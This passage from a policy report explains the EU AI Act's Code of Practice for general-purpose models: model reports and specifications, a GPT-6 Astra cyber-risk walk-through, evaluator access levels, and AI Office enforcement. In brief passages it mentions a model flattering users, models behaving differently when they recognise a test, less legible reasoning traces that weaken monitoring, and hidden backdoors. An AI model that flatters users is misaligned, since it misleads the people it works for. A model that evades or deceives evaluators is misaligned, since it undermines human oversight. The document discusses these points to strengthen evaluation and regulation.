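The provider gives the results to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report, normally by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it submits an interim report first. The full report must justify the decision to proceed, list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and compare the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples are especially useful to a reviewer because a few transcripts often reveal a broken test even when the average score looks normal.

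The provider normally updates the report on its most capable models at least every six months. It need only publish a summary, and the Code requires that only as far as is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. CSET criticises this as a serious limit on public scrutiny.

Under Measure 7.1, the report must also include a model specification, the provider's written account of how it intends the model to behave. This must cover the principles the model should follow, how it should prioritise conflicting principles and instructions, the topics on which it should refuse, and the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a user's first message).

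Providers need to put their intentions for a model in writing because a capability test can measure what the model does but not whether the provider intended it. In 2025, OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after noticing that the model flattered users, which conflicted with its published specification. With a written specification, an auditor can write test requests for each principle and count how often the model departs from it.

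The specification's usefulness depends on its detail, but the Code does not set how detailed it must be. Chan (2026) argues in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* that it must include every detail that could significantly affect a systemic risk. For example, a ban on helping people obtain biological weapons leaves open whether the model may give general facts about them. An early version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude asked the model to prefer the response that most supports freedom, equality and brotherhood, but two testers could easily disagree about whether a response meets that standard.

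Principles can also conflict. A specification with 30 principles has 435 pairs (30 × 29 ÷ 2), though Chan gives a figure of more than 800, which seems to count each pair twice. Chan thinks a provider need only resolve conflicts that could significantly affect systemic risk, such as between honesty and withholding dangerous information. He also suggests looking for omissions. If a company advertises that its model can work alone for long periods but its specification doesn't cover autonomy, the AI Office should ask whether the omission was deliberate.

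Chan reads the Code as requiring the provider to report the system prompts of all its own products, but not those of other companies' products. The model maker's report would therefore not include the prompt that the software vendor wrote for the bank's customer assistant. Chan's reading rests on an argument about the Code's purpose, and the AI Office could disagree.

### One risk followed through: GPT-6 Astra and cyber offence

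OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's Model Report goes to the AI Office, but readers can follow one risk through most of the Code's steps using the system card and OpenAI's other public statements.

In a cyber offence scenario, a criminal group with no skilled hackers might name a target, such as a hospital network, and leave the rest to the model. The "Critical" tier in OpenAI's own risk framework, the Preparedness Framework, is close to this. A model reaches that tier if, without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them. It also reaches the tier if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

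Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical capabilities. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one tier lower, at "High". Announcing a possible Critical rating before the evidence was conclusive is a practical way to build in a safety margin. By launch, *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) stated that Astra meets the Critical threshold.

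Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives two scores on tests of exploiting software flaws, 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. A score of 100% shows that the model is strong, but ExploitBench can no longer measure how strong, or whether the next model is stronger. ExploitGym still can. Neither score translates directly into the tier, which concerns many real, well-protected systems. Because of this problem of external validity, OpenAI needed expert judgement as well as scores.

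The rating led OpenAI to delay public access, Mathrubhumi (2026) reported. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and monitoring among the new restrictions. According to Android Central, users could use Astra at launch for defensive work such as secure code review, but OpenAI blocked it from writing exploits. Trusted users in a programme called Daybreak were to get more access later.

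OpenAI therefore released a model that it considered capable of serious attacks, because it judged that its safeguards would prevent them. The Code allows this, but it makes the tests in Appendix 3.3 more important than the capability scores. An auditor should concentrate on the boundary between permitted and blocked work, because code reviewers and attackers both begin by looking for flaws. The auditor should also ask whether OpenAI has defined a cyber tier above Critical, since the Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached.

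A model's risk can change after release. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. The Code lists a material change in how a model is used or built into systems as a reason to update the Model Report, so an auditor could ask to see the update. Park reports in *OpenAI's Astra System Card Confirms First Model to Reach Critical Cybersecurity Threshold* that Astra's internal reasoning traces are much less legible than its predecessor's. A provider should tell the AI Office about this kind of change under Measure 7.5, because it can make monitoring less effective.

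### Signatories and non-signatories

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. That is fewer than the 26 or so that Kroet (2025) reported in August 2025. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

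*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Meta declined to sign the code of practice. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the Commission's list of signatories either. Many of the companies on the list probably have no systemic-risk model. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chapter's drafters wrote that they had expected only 5 to 15 providers to have systemic-risk duties.

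The Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Bertuzzi reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines. Signing commits a provider to the Code but does not show that it complies.

A non-signatory has the same legal duties and must prove compliance in another way. The Commission's guidelines suggest a gap analysis, in which the provider compares its own measures with the Code's. If Meta uses no risk tiers, for instance, it would have to explain how else it determines when a model is too dangerous to release. ALLAI, a Dutch AI policy organisation, writes in its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) that non-signatories may also need independent evaluations and extensive documentation. It expects them to face more scrutiny.

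*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, an Oxford study, offers a starting point for a gap analysis. It matches each safety measure in the Code's third draft with passages from the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including Meta. It does not assess whether those companies comply, and a published policy does not prove that a company follows it.

### What counts as "state of the art"

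Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the "state of the art" but does not define the phrase. One can object that providers cannot know in advance what will satisfy the AI Office, and that a careless provider can call almost any test state of the art.

The Code's glossary defines best practice as what providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best available way to assess and mitigate systemic risks. It defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". A provider that only copies its competitors has therefore not done enough. However, the Code allows a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk, and encourages alternatives that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently.

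They had good reason not to list approved tests. A list from July 2025 would be badly out of date by now, and ExploitBench shows how quickly a test can stop being informative. They also had reason to ask for more than firms commonly did. That same month, CSET cited a review in which fewer than half of the firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

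But no one can tell from the definition where the forefront is on a given day, and many of the people who know work for the few companies subject to the rule. The drafters asked the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and the AI Office to give guidance as methods develop.

Auditors can make a more practical check under Measure 10.1. A provider that relies on a method as best practice, state of the art or something more innovative must record why it chose that method and show the record to the AI Office on request. An auditor can compare the record with the methods other developers and researchers had published by the date of the test. If a stronger method was available and the record does not explain why the provider rejected it, the provider will struggle to defend its choice.

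## Evaluation of models by independent outsiders

A provider that chooses and runs its own tests has a commercial interest in the results. The Act does little about this, since Recital 114 mentions adversarial testing through "internal or independent external testing", so a provider can keep all of it in-house. Under the Code of Practice, however, a signatory must normally also have independent outsiders evaluate a systemic-risk model before release (Appendix 3.5 of the safety and security chapter, by Samwald and colleagues).

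### How an option became an expectation

The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* quotes a commitment in the Code's first draft to "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", which the AI Office or suitable third parties could carry out.

Industry groups objected that the Code's drafters were reviving an idea lawmakers had rejected. CCIA Europe's *EU's GPAI Code* (2024), a technology lobby group's statement on the second draft, listed mandatory third-party assessment among the ideas that legislators had explicitly rejected while negotiating the Act. Kroet reported that DOT Europe, another lobby group, made a similar complaint about the third draft in March 2025, saying that the Act contains no such obligation. DOT Europe is correct about the Act, but the Code is voluntary.

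Microsoft's *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) objected that few outsiders could assess systemic risks in models and that nobody had settled how to tell whether an external test was valid. Microsoft wanted the Code to encourage outside assessment before release only if a model posed additional risks compared with existing models, the provider lacked enough in-house expertise, and qualified assessors were available. The expertise condition would have excused most of the largest developers, since they employ many of the specialists. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, warned that mandatory assessments could expose intellectual property and create bottlenecks.

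By contrast, Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, compared internal testing to letting providers write and grade their own exams. They pointed to Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as companies where profit incentives had undermined internal checks. EU law already requires outside scrutiny of medical devices, machines and very large online platforms. They argued that a carmaker can demand certificates from its suppliers, while a small company building on a large model has to accept what the provider offers. The bank in the earlier example is probably in a similar position.

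One weakness of the comparison with machines is that model evaluators mostly lack the settled standards a boiler inspector checks against. But immature methods also make a provider's own tests less reliable, so they are a poor reason to rely on those tests alone. The shortage of assessors was the better objection. Soder and Oueslati accepted it and proposed exempting providers that could not find a qualified assessor in a four-week search. The final Code has a very similar exception.

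Even critics of industry disagreed about how strict the third draft was. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation, objected that companies could avoid outside assessment by citing internal expertise or a "similarly safe" model. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, welcomed changes that made it harder for providers to exempt themselves. The final text no longer lets companies avoid outside assessment by citing internal expertise, but they can still do so by citing a similarly safe model.

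The leading developers use outside testers. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, accepts in its *FMF Technical Report on Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outsiders can add expertise and independence "in appropriate contexts". The dispute was mainly about who decides which contexts are appropriate.

### Who counts as an independent evaluator

Under the Code, an independent external evaluator does not depend on the provider financially, operationally or in its management, and reaches its conclusions free from the provider's control. The evaluator must have significant expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and suitable information security. It must also agree to protect commercial secrets if it needs access to them.

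A provider may pay for an outside evaluation, but the Code sets no threshold for when the fee makes the evaluator financially dependent. An auditor should ask what share of the evaluator's income comes from the provider, because an evaluator that gets 60% of its income from one provider is far more dependent than one that gets 2%. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund instead, partly because philanthropic support for evaluators is unpredictable. Government institutes avoid the problem of fees and, as the UK AI Security Institute points out, can also bring national security expertise to a test.

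Appendix 3.5 applies to each systemic risk separately. A provider that hires a cybersecurity firm to test for cyber offence still needs someone qualified to test for harmful manipulation, unless an exception applies to that risk.

These commitments do not bind non-signatories such as Meta, whose global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, criticised the Code's "over-reach", according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025).

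### The exception for a similarly safe or safer model

A provider can skip outside evaluation of a risk if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have gone on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or have passed the full risk assessment and been covered by a Model Report to the AI Office. The provider must also know the reference model well, and the Code assumes this if the provider built it. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

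The new model must then pass the comparison of benchmark scores and risk scenarios. The provider may disregard minor capability gains that do not materially increase the risk, but it must not know of any other difference, such as in tools or safeguards, that could do so.

To decide whether a model could be tested in less depth, the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) counted models as similar if most AI safety researchers would expect them to have very similar risks. The final criteria depend less on outside opinion and more on what the provider itself measures, knows and foresees. This makes them easier to apply, but also easier to interpret too loosely.

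A provider can make a new model appear no more capable than its predecessor by choosing a benchmark that no longer distinguishes between strong models. For example, GPT-6 Astra already scores 100% on ExploitBench, so no successor could score higher. To check for this, an auditor needs the results of every relevant benchmark the provider ran, including any it left out of its justification, and a rerun of both models on a test that neither has mastered.

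Small increases can also accumulate. Suppose the reference model scores 50% on a set of hacking tasks, and each new model scores one point more than the last. The tenth successor scores 60%, but if the provider always uses the latest model as the new reference, no single comparison shows a gain of more than one point. The Code's criteria do not expressly require outsiders to have tested the reference model. An auditor should therefore trace the reference models back to the last one that outsiders tested and compare the newest model with it.

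Weak testing of the new model has the same effect. If the provider gave the reference model a web browser and 50 attempts at each task but gave the new one no tools and five attempts, the scores are not comparable. The difference in test conditions would be visible in the test logs.

The Model Report must explain how both models meet the criteria, which gives the AI Office specific claims to check. The public has much less to check, because the exception can also remove the duties to publish a summary of the report and to give evaluators free access after release. Outsiders can still test the versions on sale and read the advertising. If a provider advertises its new model as a great advance in finding software flaws, it will have trouble explaining why the model is no riskier for cyber offence.

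If the reference model later loses its safe status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped, which is a long time for a model that may already have millions of users.

### The exception for a failed search

The other exception applies when a provider cannot appoint a qualified evaluator despite searching early and promptly notifying the evaluators it identifies. The provider may then continue without outside evaluators, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a search.

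Some providers will search in good faith and still fail to find an independent evaluator, because there are so few. But a provider could also make failure likely by advertising too late, offering too little money, demanding unusual qualifications, or insisting on contract terms that no independent body would sign.

The dates are the easiest thing to check. A call that stays open for 20 business days, followed by a 20-day evaluation, takes eight weeks, not counting contract negotiations. For a release on 1 October 2026, the provider would have had to open the call by 6 August. A call opened in September would suggest that the provider never expected to use the results before release.

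An auditor should also read the call for evaluators, the applications, the reasons for each rejection and the draft contracts. Rejected evaluators are a useful source because they know what the provider offered. The provider must justify the absence of outside evaluators in the Model Report, and the auditor can check whether it allowed for more uncertainty. If the safety margin is the same as for an earlier model that outsiders evaluated, the provider needs to explain why.

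The opening principles of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) call for measures that withstand companies' attempts to get round the Code, and for the AI Office to review any that may not.

### Working conditions before release

Evaluators can't do much with only a chat window and three days. Appendix 3.4 therefore sets working conditions for both outside evaluators and the provider's own test teams.

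The evaluator must have adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes a version with as few safeguards as possible, such as a "helpful-only" model that its makers have not trained to refuse harmful requests. It can also include the model's chains-of-thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and its internals:

- **Activations** are the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes an input.
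- **Gradients** measure how a small change to the input or the parameters would change the result.
- **Logits** are the raw scores that the model gives to each possible next token before it produces one.

The words "as appropriate" allow a provider to argue that a particular test needs only text answers, or that deeper access would put the model's security at risk. The Code requires the provider to consider those risks and protect against them.

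The provider must also supply relevant information, such as the system prompt, training data, test sets and past results. If a model refuses to explain how to culture a dangerous microbe, for instance, an evaluator who has seen the system prompt can better judge whether the model lacks the knowledge or is following an instruction.

The evaluator needs enough computing power to run long tests and repeat them, and engineering help to find software faults that artificially lower scores. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and test methods. That time has to cover designing or adapting the tests, fixing and running them, and analysing the results.

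A provider may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external tests without the evaluator's express permission. If it could keep the questions, it might train its next model on them, and the test would become useless.

The provider must describe in its Model Report the access and resources that outside evaluators received, or arrange for the evaluators to send this information to the AI Office themselves. It must also explain its choice of evaluators and include any available reports from them, as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. An auditor working for the provider should compare this account with the evaluators' contracts and access logs.

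### Access after release

After a model goes on the market, Measure 3.5 of the Code requires the provider to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, including both versions' chains-of-thought where these exist. The provider must also publish its criteria for choosing among applicants. These duties do not apply to a risk for which the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

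The measure also bans legal or technical retaliation, such as lawsuits or account closures, against evaluators for their testing or for publishing their findings. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, create a significant danger to the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the provider's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

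Under that procedure, the provider may not delay or block publication of the findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk.

Appendix 3.5 sets no equivalent deadline for evaluations before release, so the evaluators who carry them out depend largely on their contracts. A customer who reads a favourable outside evaluation should ask whether the evaluator could have published an unfavourable one.

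### What each level of access can show

The Code requires "adequate" and "appropriate" access without defining either term in technical detail. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access into three dimensions: access to the model, information about it, and time.

Access to the model can be black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs, sometimes including the chain-of-thought. It also covers using helpful-only versions of the model and switching off the filters. Grey-box access adds limited views of the internals and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model. White-box access adds full use of activations, gradients and logits, and lets the evaluator define the fine-tuning objective.

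Grey-box access has a large statistical advantage for rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only read outputs needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it even once:

ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 30,000

An evaluator with access to log-probabilities (logarithms of the probability that the model assigns to each token) can calculate how likely the model is to give a particular dangerous answer by adding up the values for its tokens. A total of −9.21 corresponds to a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the calculation takes only one pass through the model. This works only for wording that the evaluator has thought of, and the model may have thousands of other ways to give the same advice.

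Charnock and colleagues distinguish minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure of four kinds of information: training data, the set-up in which the model will run, the provider's own evaluations, and its safeguards. For internal evaluations, a minimal disclosure might be a yes-or-no statement, such as OpenAI's assurance to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Substantial disclosure adds methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals. Comprehensive disclosure adds full reports and transcripts, which an outsider needs to check whether the provider's conclusions follow from its tests.

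Charnock and colleagues find that evaluators with one to three weeks of access can often identify only obvious vulnerabilities, because they have to rely on existing tests and can rarely repeat a test that fails. With longer access, evaluators can build tests for the particular model, but the model may change in the meantime, so that they end up testing something rather different from what the provider releases.

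The three dimensions can partly compensate for each other. Log-probabilities, for instance, save time by reducing the number of samples an evaluator needs. But a complete description of the training data will not reveal a backdoor that only white-box tests can find, and an evaluator with four days can make little use of thousands of pages of documents.

Charnock and colleagues use these dimensions to define three access levels, AL1 to AL3. The levels describe an evaluator's access to one model, not the assurance that an audit of a whole company provides.

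| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including chains-of-thought, helpful-only versions, versions from during training, and control of filters | System prompt, model specification, topics in the training data, statements about internal results, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Basic assurance; probably finds only obvious vulnerabilities |
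| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, and filter responses | Adds internal test methods and details of how the model connects to tools and data | At least 20 business days | More reliable estimates of capability and targeted tests of safeguards |
| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, logits, custom fine-tuning objectives and full access to filters | Adds a detailed breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Probably the most accurate results, including on the limits of capability and the provider's own claims |

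Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 when the release decision depends on the evaluation. An AL1 evaluation that finds no problems therefore does not show that a powerful new model is safe.

They match AL1 to "best practice" under the Code, AL2 to the "state of the art" and AL3 to methods beyond it. They consider AL1 the minimum the Code allows, but add that best practice may not be enough to comply. That caution fits the Code's recitals, under which appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art. If they have matched the levels correctly, many powerful models need AL2.

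The match is only an interpretation, based on public information about what companies have provided. The evidence for AL2 comes from separate cases, such as fine-tuning in one and log-probabilities in another. It shows that each kind of access is feasible, but not that any evaluator has had them all together. Charnock and colleagues still think AL2 is "clearly within reach". The evidence for AL3 comes from open models, and they found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box access on a closed model.

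The paper also describes the AEF-1 standard, which sets minimum operating conditions for external evaluations. It requires that evaluators have enough technical access to assess the subject of the evaluation. It recommends that they receive the system prompt, information on training, existing internal results and known vulnerabilities where these matter for a trustworthy result. If customers will be able to fine-tune a model, the AI Evaluator Forum recommends that evaluators be able to do so too. This seems sensible, because they would otherwise be testing a safer product than the one customers get.

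### Security costs and safeguards

Giving outside evaluators deeper access to a model creates risks. Log-probabilities can reveal details of the model's size and architecture, and access to activations and gradients makes it easier to reconstruct parts of it. A list of successful attacks on a filter would be valuable to criminals if it leaked. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only version for a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

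Most of the safeguards that Charnock and colleagues propose are already common in other industries. A provider can keep the parameters on its own servers and let evaluators run approved operations through an API. It can give them temporary accounts that expire automatically, restrict each person to what the task requires, and log what they do. It can show the most sensitive documents only in a supervised room and use non-disclosure agreements for the rest. Secure enclaves, protected areas of hardware, could let evaluators run tests without seeing the model's secrets, although current versions need all parties to be online at the same time.

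Outside evaluation takes staff time, which is scarce just before a release. A common standard such as AEF-1 would reduce the negotiation, and a single contact person at the provider would help with the remaining work. An auditor should be sceptical if a provider refuses grey-box access on security grounds but cannot explain why access through its own servers would not resolve the security concern.

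### How much access evaluators have had

Many evaluators have had less than the 20 business days the Code recommends. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a British evaluation organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, though elsewhere they give the figure as one week. Either figure is at most a quarter of the recommended time.

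The table uses the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which draws partly on the companies' answers to a survey.

| Company and model | Outside evaluators | Deepest access reported | Longest access reported | Publication by evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Early version of the model | Not given | After company review |
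| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named organisations | Helpful-only or base model | Over 2 and up to 3 weeks | Free for tests run on the released model; otherwise after company review |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | Black-box, filters off | Over 3 and up to 5 weeks | Not given |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed | Helpful-only or base model | Over 5 weeks | After company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese state research academy | Helpful-only or base model | Not given | Free after release |

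The Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

All the access in the table is black-box by Charnock and colleagues' definition, so none of it reaches AL2. OpenAI's longest evaluation lasted at most 15 business days, so it also falls short of AL1. xAI reports giving evaluators more than five weeks, which conflicts with Charnock and colleagues' statement that no leading company appears to have given them more than 20 business days. xAI did not name the evaluators, so outsiders cannot easily check its figure.

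The figures also reflect the best access each company gave any evaluator. OpenAI's nine organisations included METR, the UK institute and its American counterpart, but OpenAI may have given only one of the nine the maximum of three weeks, and a different one the helpful-only model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 came out before the model duties began to apply in August 2025, so short or shallow access to them would not have breached those duties.

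The evaluators' independence also varied. Google DeepMind let its evaluators choose their methods, but its own staff rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports. OpenAI checked its summaries with the evaluators for accuracy but kept the final say over what went into the system card. Both companies' accounts therefore contain outside evidence, but each company decided how to present it.

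Since then, tests have become more demanding. OpenAI explains in its 2026 guidance on third-party evaluations that many earlier tests treated a model like a chatbot, asking it a question and judging the answer. Current models use tools and keep track of information over many steps, so an evaluator also has to build a realistic working environment and inspect long records of what the model did. Twenty business days is a tighter limit for that work than for a set of questions. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

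A 2026 system card is useful evidence of outside evaluation only if it gives, for each evaluator, the risk it tested, the model version it had, the dates of its access, and who controlled publication. If the card only names well-known evaluators, a customer should ask the provider for the missing details. The provider should already have most of them, since the Model Report must describe the access and resources that evaluators received.

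## Inspections and investigations by the AI Office

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, acting for the Commission, has had the power to request information from providers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models, require changes and impose fines. It can demand access to a model, whereas outside evaluators have only the access the provider chooses to give them.

Most contact between the AI Office and providers is less formal. In the year before that date, AI Office staff held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers about how they assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission calls these dialogues its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. A case that went through every formal step would start with a request for information (Article 91 of the Act), followed by an evaluation of the model (Article 92), a demand for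 measures (Article 93), preliminary findings, and a fine (Article 101). The Commission can skip steps, and in an emergency it can block a model before investigating.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out much of the detailed procedure. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

### Requests for information

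A provider has a legal duty to answer a formal request. If it does not, the Commission can send another, and continued failure to respond can lead to a fine, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains.

The AI Office has sources of information besides providers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* mentions a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on a model. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission also reserves the right to interview a company's staff. A provider's written answers therefore need to match what its engineers would say in an interview.

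As a downstream provider, the bank from the earlier example can complain if the model maker withholds documentation that the bank is entitled to. If the Commission opens proceedings after such a complaint, it must let the bank give its views before dropping the case.

### Access to the model

To evaluate a model, the Commission can adopt a decision requesting access. The decision must specify the technical means, components, conditions and deadline. Access can cover the model's weights (its parameters), its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with it. It can include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". For example, if a safety engineer at the company can switch off the filters on an internal copy, the Commission's testers can ask to do the same. This access is deeper than AL3,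 the highest level that Charnock and colleagues propose for outside evaluators.

Access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission would have trouble justifying a demand for the model's weights if it only wanted to know whether a filter blocks certain requests. It would have a much stronger case if it suspected a backdoor that ordinary questions cannot reveal.

The provider must also remove technical limits that would seriously impede the tests, and the decision can set a minimum speed. Speed matters because, at one request a minute, the 30,000 attempts needed to catch an answer that appears about once in 10,000 would take three weeks.

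The Commission may require the provider to switch off any logging that could record the Commission's access, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. As in outside evaluations, the provider should not see the test questions, which could also reveal what the Commission suspects. But without logs, the provider has no record of its own to help it dispute a result or trace a leak. The Implementing Regulation does not require anyone to keep a replacement record, so a provider would be wise to ask the Commission for one before testing starts.

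### Experts who test for the Commission

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with the provider under evaluation or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider any earlier evaluations the expert has carried out for the Commission.

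These are factors to weigh, and none automatically disqualifies an expert. A strict ban could leave the Commission with very few candidates, because many organisations that can test leading models learned how by working with their developers. But a lenient approach could let a company's regular contractor judge that company's model for the regulator.

The Commission normally finds experts through an open call and can keep a list of them. It can also directly appoint members of the Act's scientific panel. The Commission says this panel has 60 members, including Samwald and Bengio, who both worked on the Code's safety and security chapter.

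A provider can object to an expert, but the objection ends the appointment only if the Commission agrees that it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. Evidence of a recent contract with a competitor would help, but a general complaint about bias would probably fail.

The AI Office will need outside help because its small team can read a lot of documents but can't run deep tests on many models at once. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July, and Fortune put the office's planned expansion at 38 people. According to Agence Europe, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before its enforcement powers took effect.

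### Measures, findings and fines

The Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk, or request that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawal has little effect on copies that people have already downloaded.

A provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. The Commission can reopen a closed case if it relied on incomplete or misleading information, if the provider breaks its commitments, or if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly.

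Interim measures are the fastest of these powers. The Commission can order a provider to keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if the evidence shows an infringement at first sight. The provider can therefore lose access to the market long before it receives any preliminary findings. If a company is about to launch a model, a delay of a few months could cost it more than the fine.

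The Commission opens formal proceedings before fining a provider. It can request information and test models earlier than that, so it may be examining a provider even if it has not opened proceedings.

The preliminary findings set out the Commission's case. The provider has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages, not counting annexes that contain only evidence. The period starts on the working day after the findings arrive. The Commission can ignore anything that arrives late. A provider that needs more time must ask before the deadline and give reasons.

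A provider can see the Commission's file only after it has received the findings. It gets the documents mentioned in the findings, with other parties' secrets blacked out. A small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see most of the file without redactions, but they may not share its contents with the provider. This protects competitors and informants, but it also means that the engineer best placed to spot a mistake in the evidence may see only a redacted version.

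The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two are equal at a turnover of €500 million:

€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million

Below that turnover, the fixed maximum of €15 million applies, so a provider with a turnover of €100 million could in principle be fined 15% of it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at over €9 billion, and compares the AI Act's 3% with maximums of 6% under the Digital Services Act and 4% under the EU's data protection law.

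The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine or, if the conduct continues, five years from the day it stops. Every request for information or access, invitation to a structured dialogue, or opening of proceedings restarts the five years. The overall limit is ten years, plus any time the case spends before the Court of Justice.

### Powers over AI systems

The AI Office supervises both models and some AI systems, and its powers under Articles 75 to 75d concern the systems. Article 75a, which the Omnibus added to the Act, covers providers and deployers "of an AI system" (Future of Life Institute, *Article 75a*). It applies to the systems that Article 75(1) places under the AI Office, mainly those that a model provider builds on its own model.

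If a retailer puts a model maker's own chatbot on its website to answer customers, the AI Office can investigate the model maker as the chatbot's provider and the retailer as its deployer. By contrast, a national authority supervises the bank's two tools.

The AI Office has all the powers of a national market surveillance authority for these systems. It can open an investigation if it has reasonable grounds to suspect non-compliance, and it can use its powers earlier, on its own initiative or after a complaint. A national authority that suspects a problem can ask the AI Office to look into it.

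The AI Office can ask the retailer for information by simple request or by decision. The retailer does not have to answer a simple request, but any reply must be correct and not misleading. Under a decision, the retailer can be fined for an incomplete answer as well as an incorrect or misleading one, and it can challenge the decision before the Court of Justice. A company should check which of the two it has received before replying.

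The AI Office can also inspect remotely or on site. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff, record the answers and seal rooms. If the company obstructs them, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not review whether the investigation is necessary.

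The AI Office may order a company to give access to its AI system and explain it, or to preserve data and documents. A retailer whose software deletes chat records after 30 days would have to stop the deletion as soon as it received an order to preserve them.

The AI Office can appoint independent external experts and auditors to help it monitor compliance. These auditors, as the Act calls them, assist the regulator, and their work does not replace an audit that a company commissions. If a company does not comply, the AI Office can recover all its supervision and enforcement costs from that company, including staff costs. The retailer could then have to pay these on top of any fine.

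### The first requests and the OpenAI and Anthropic cases

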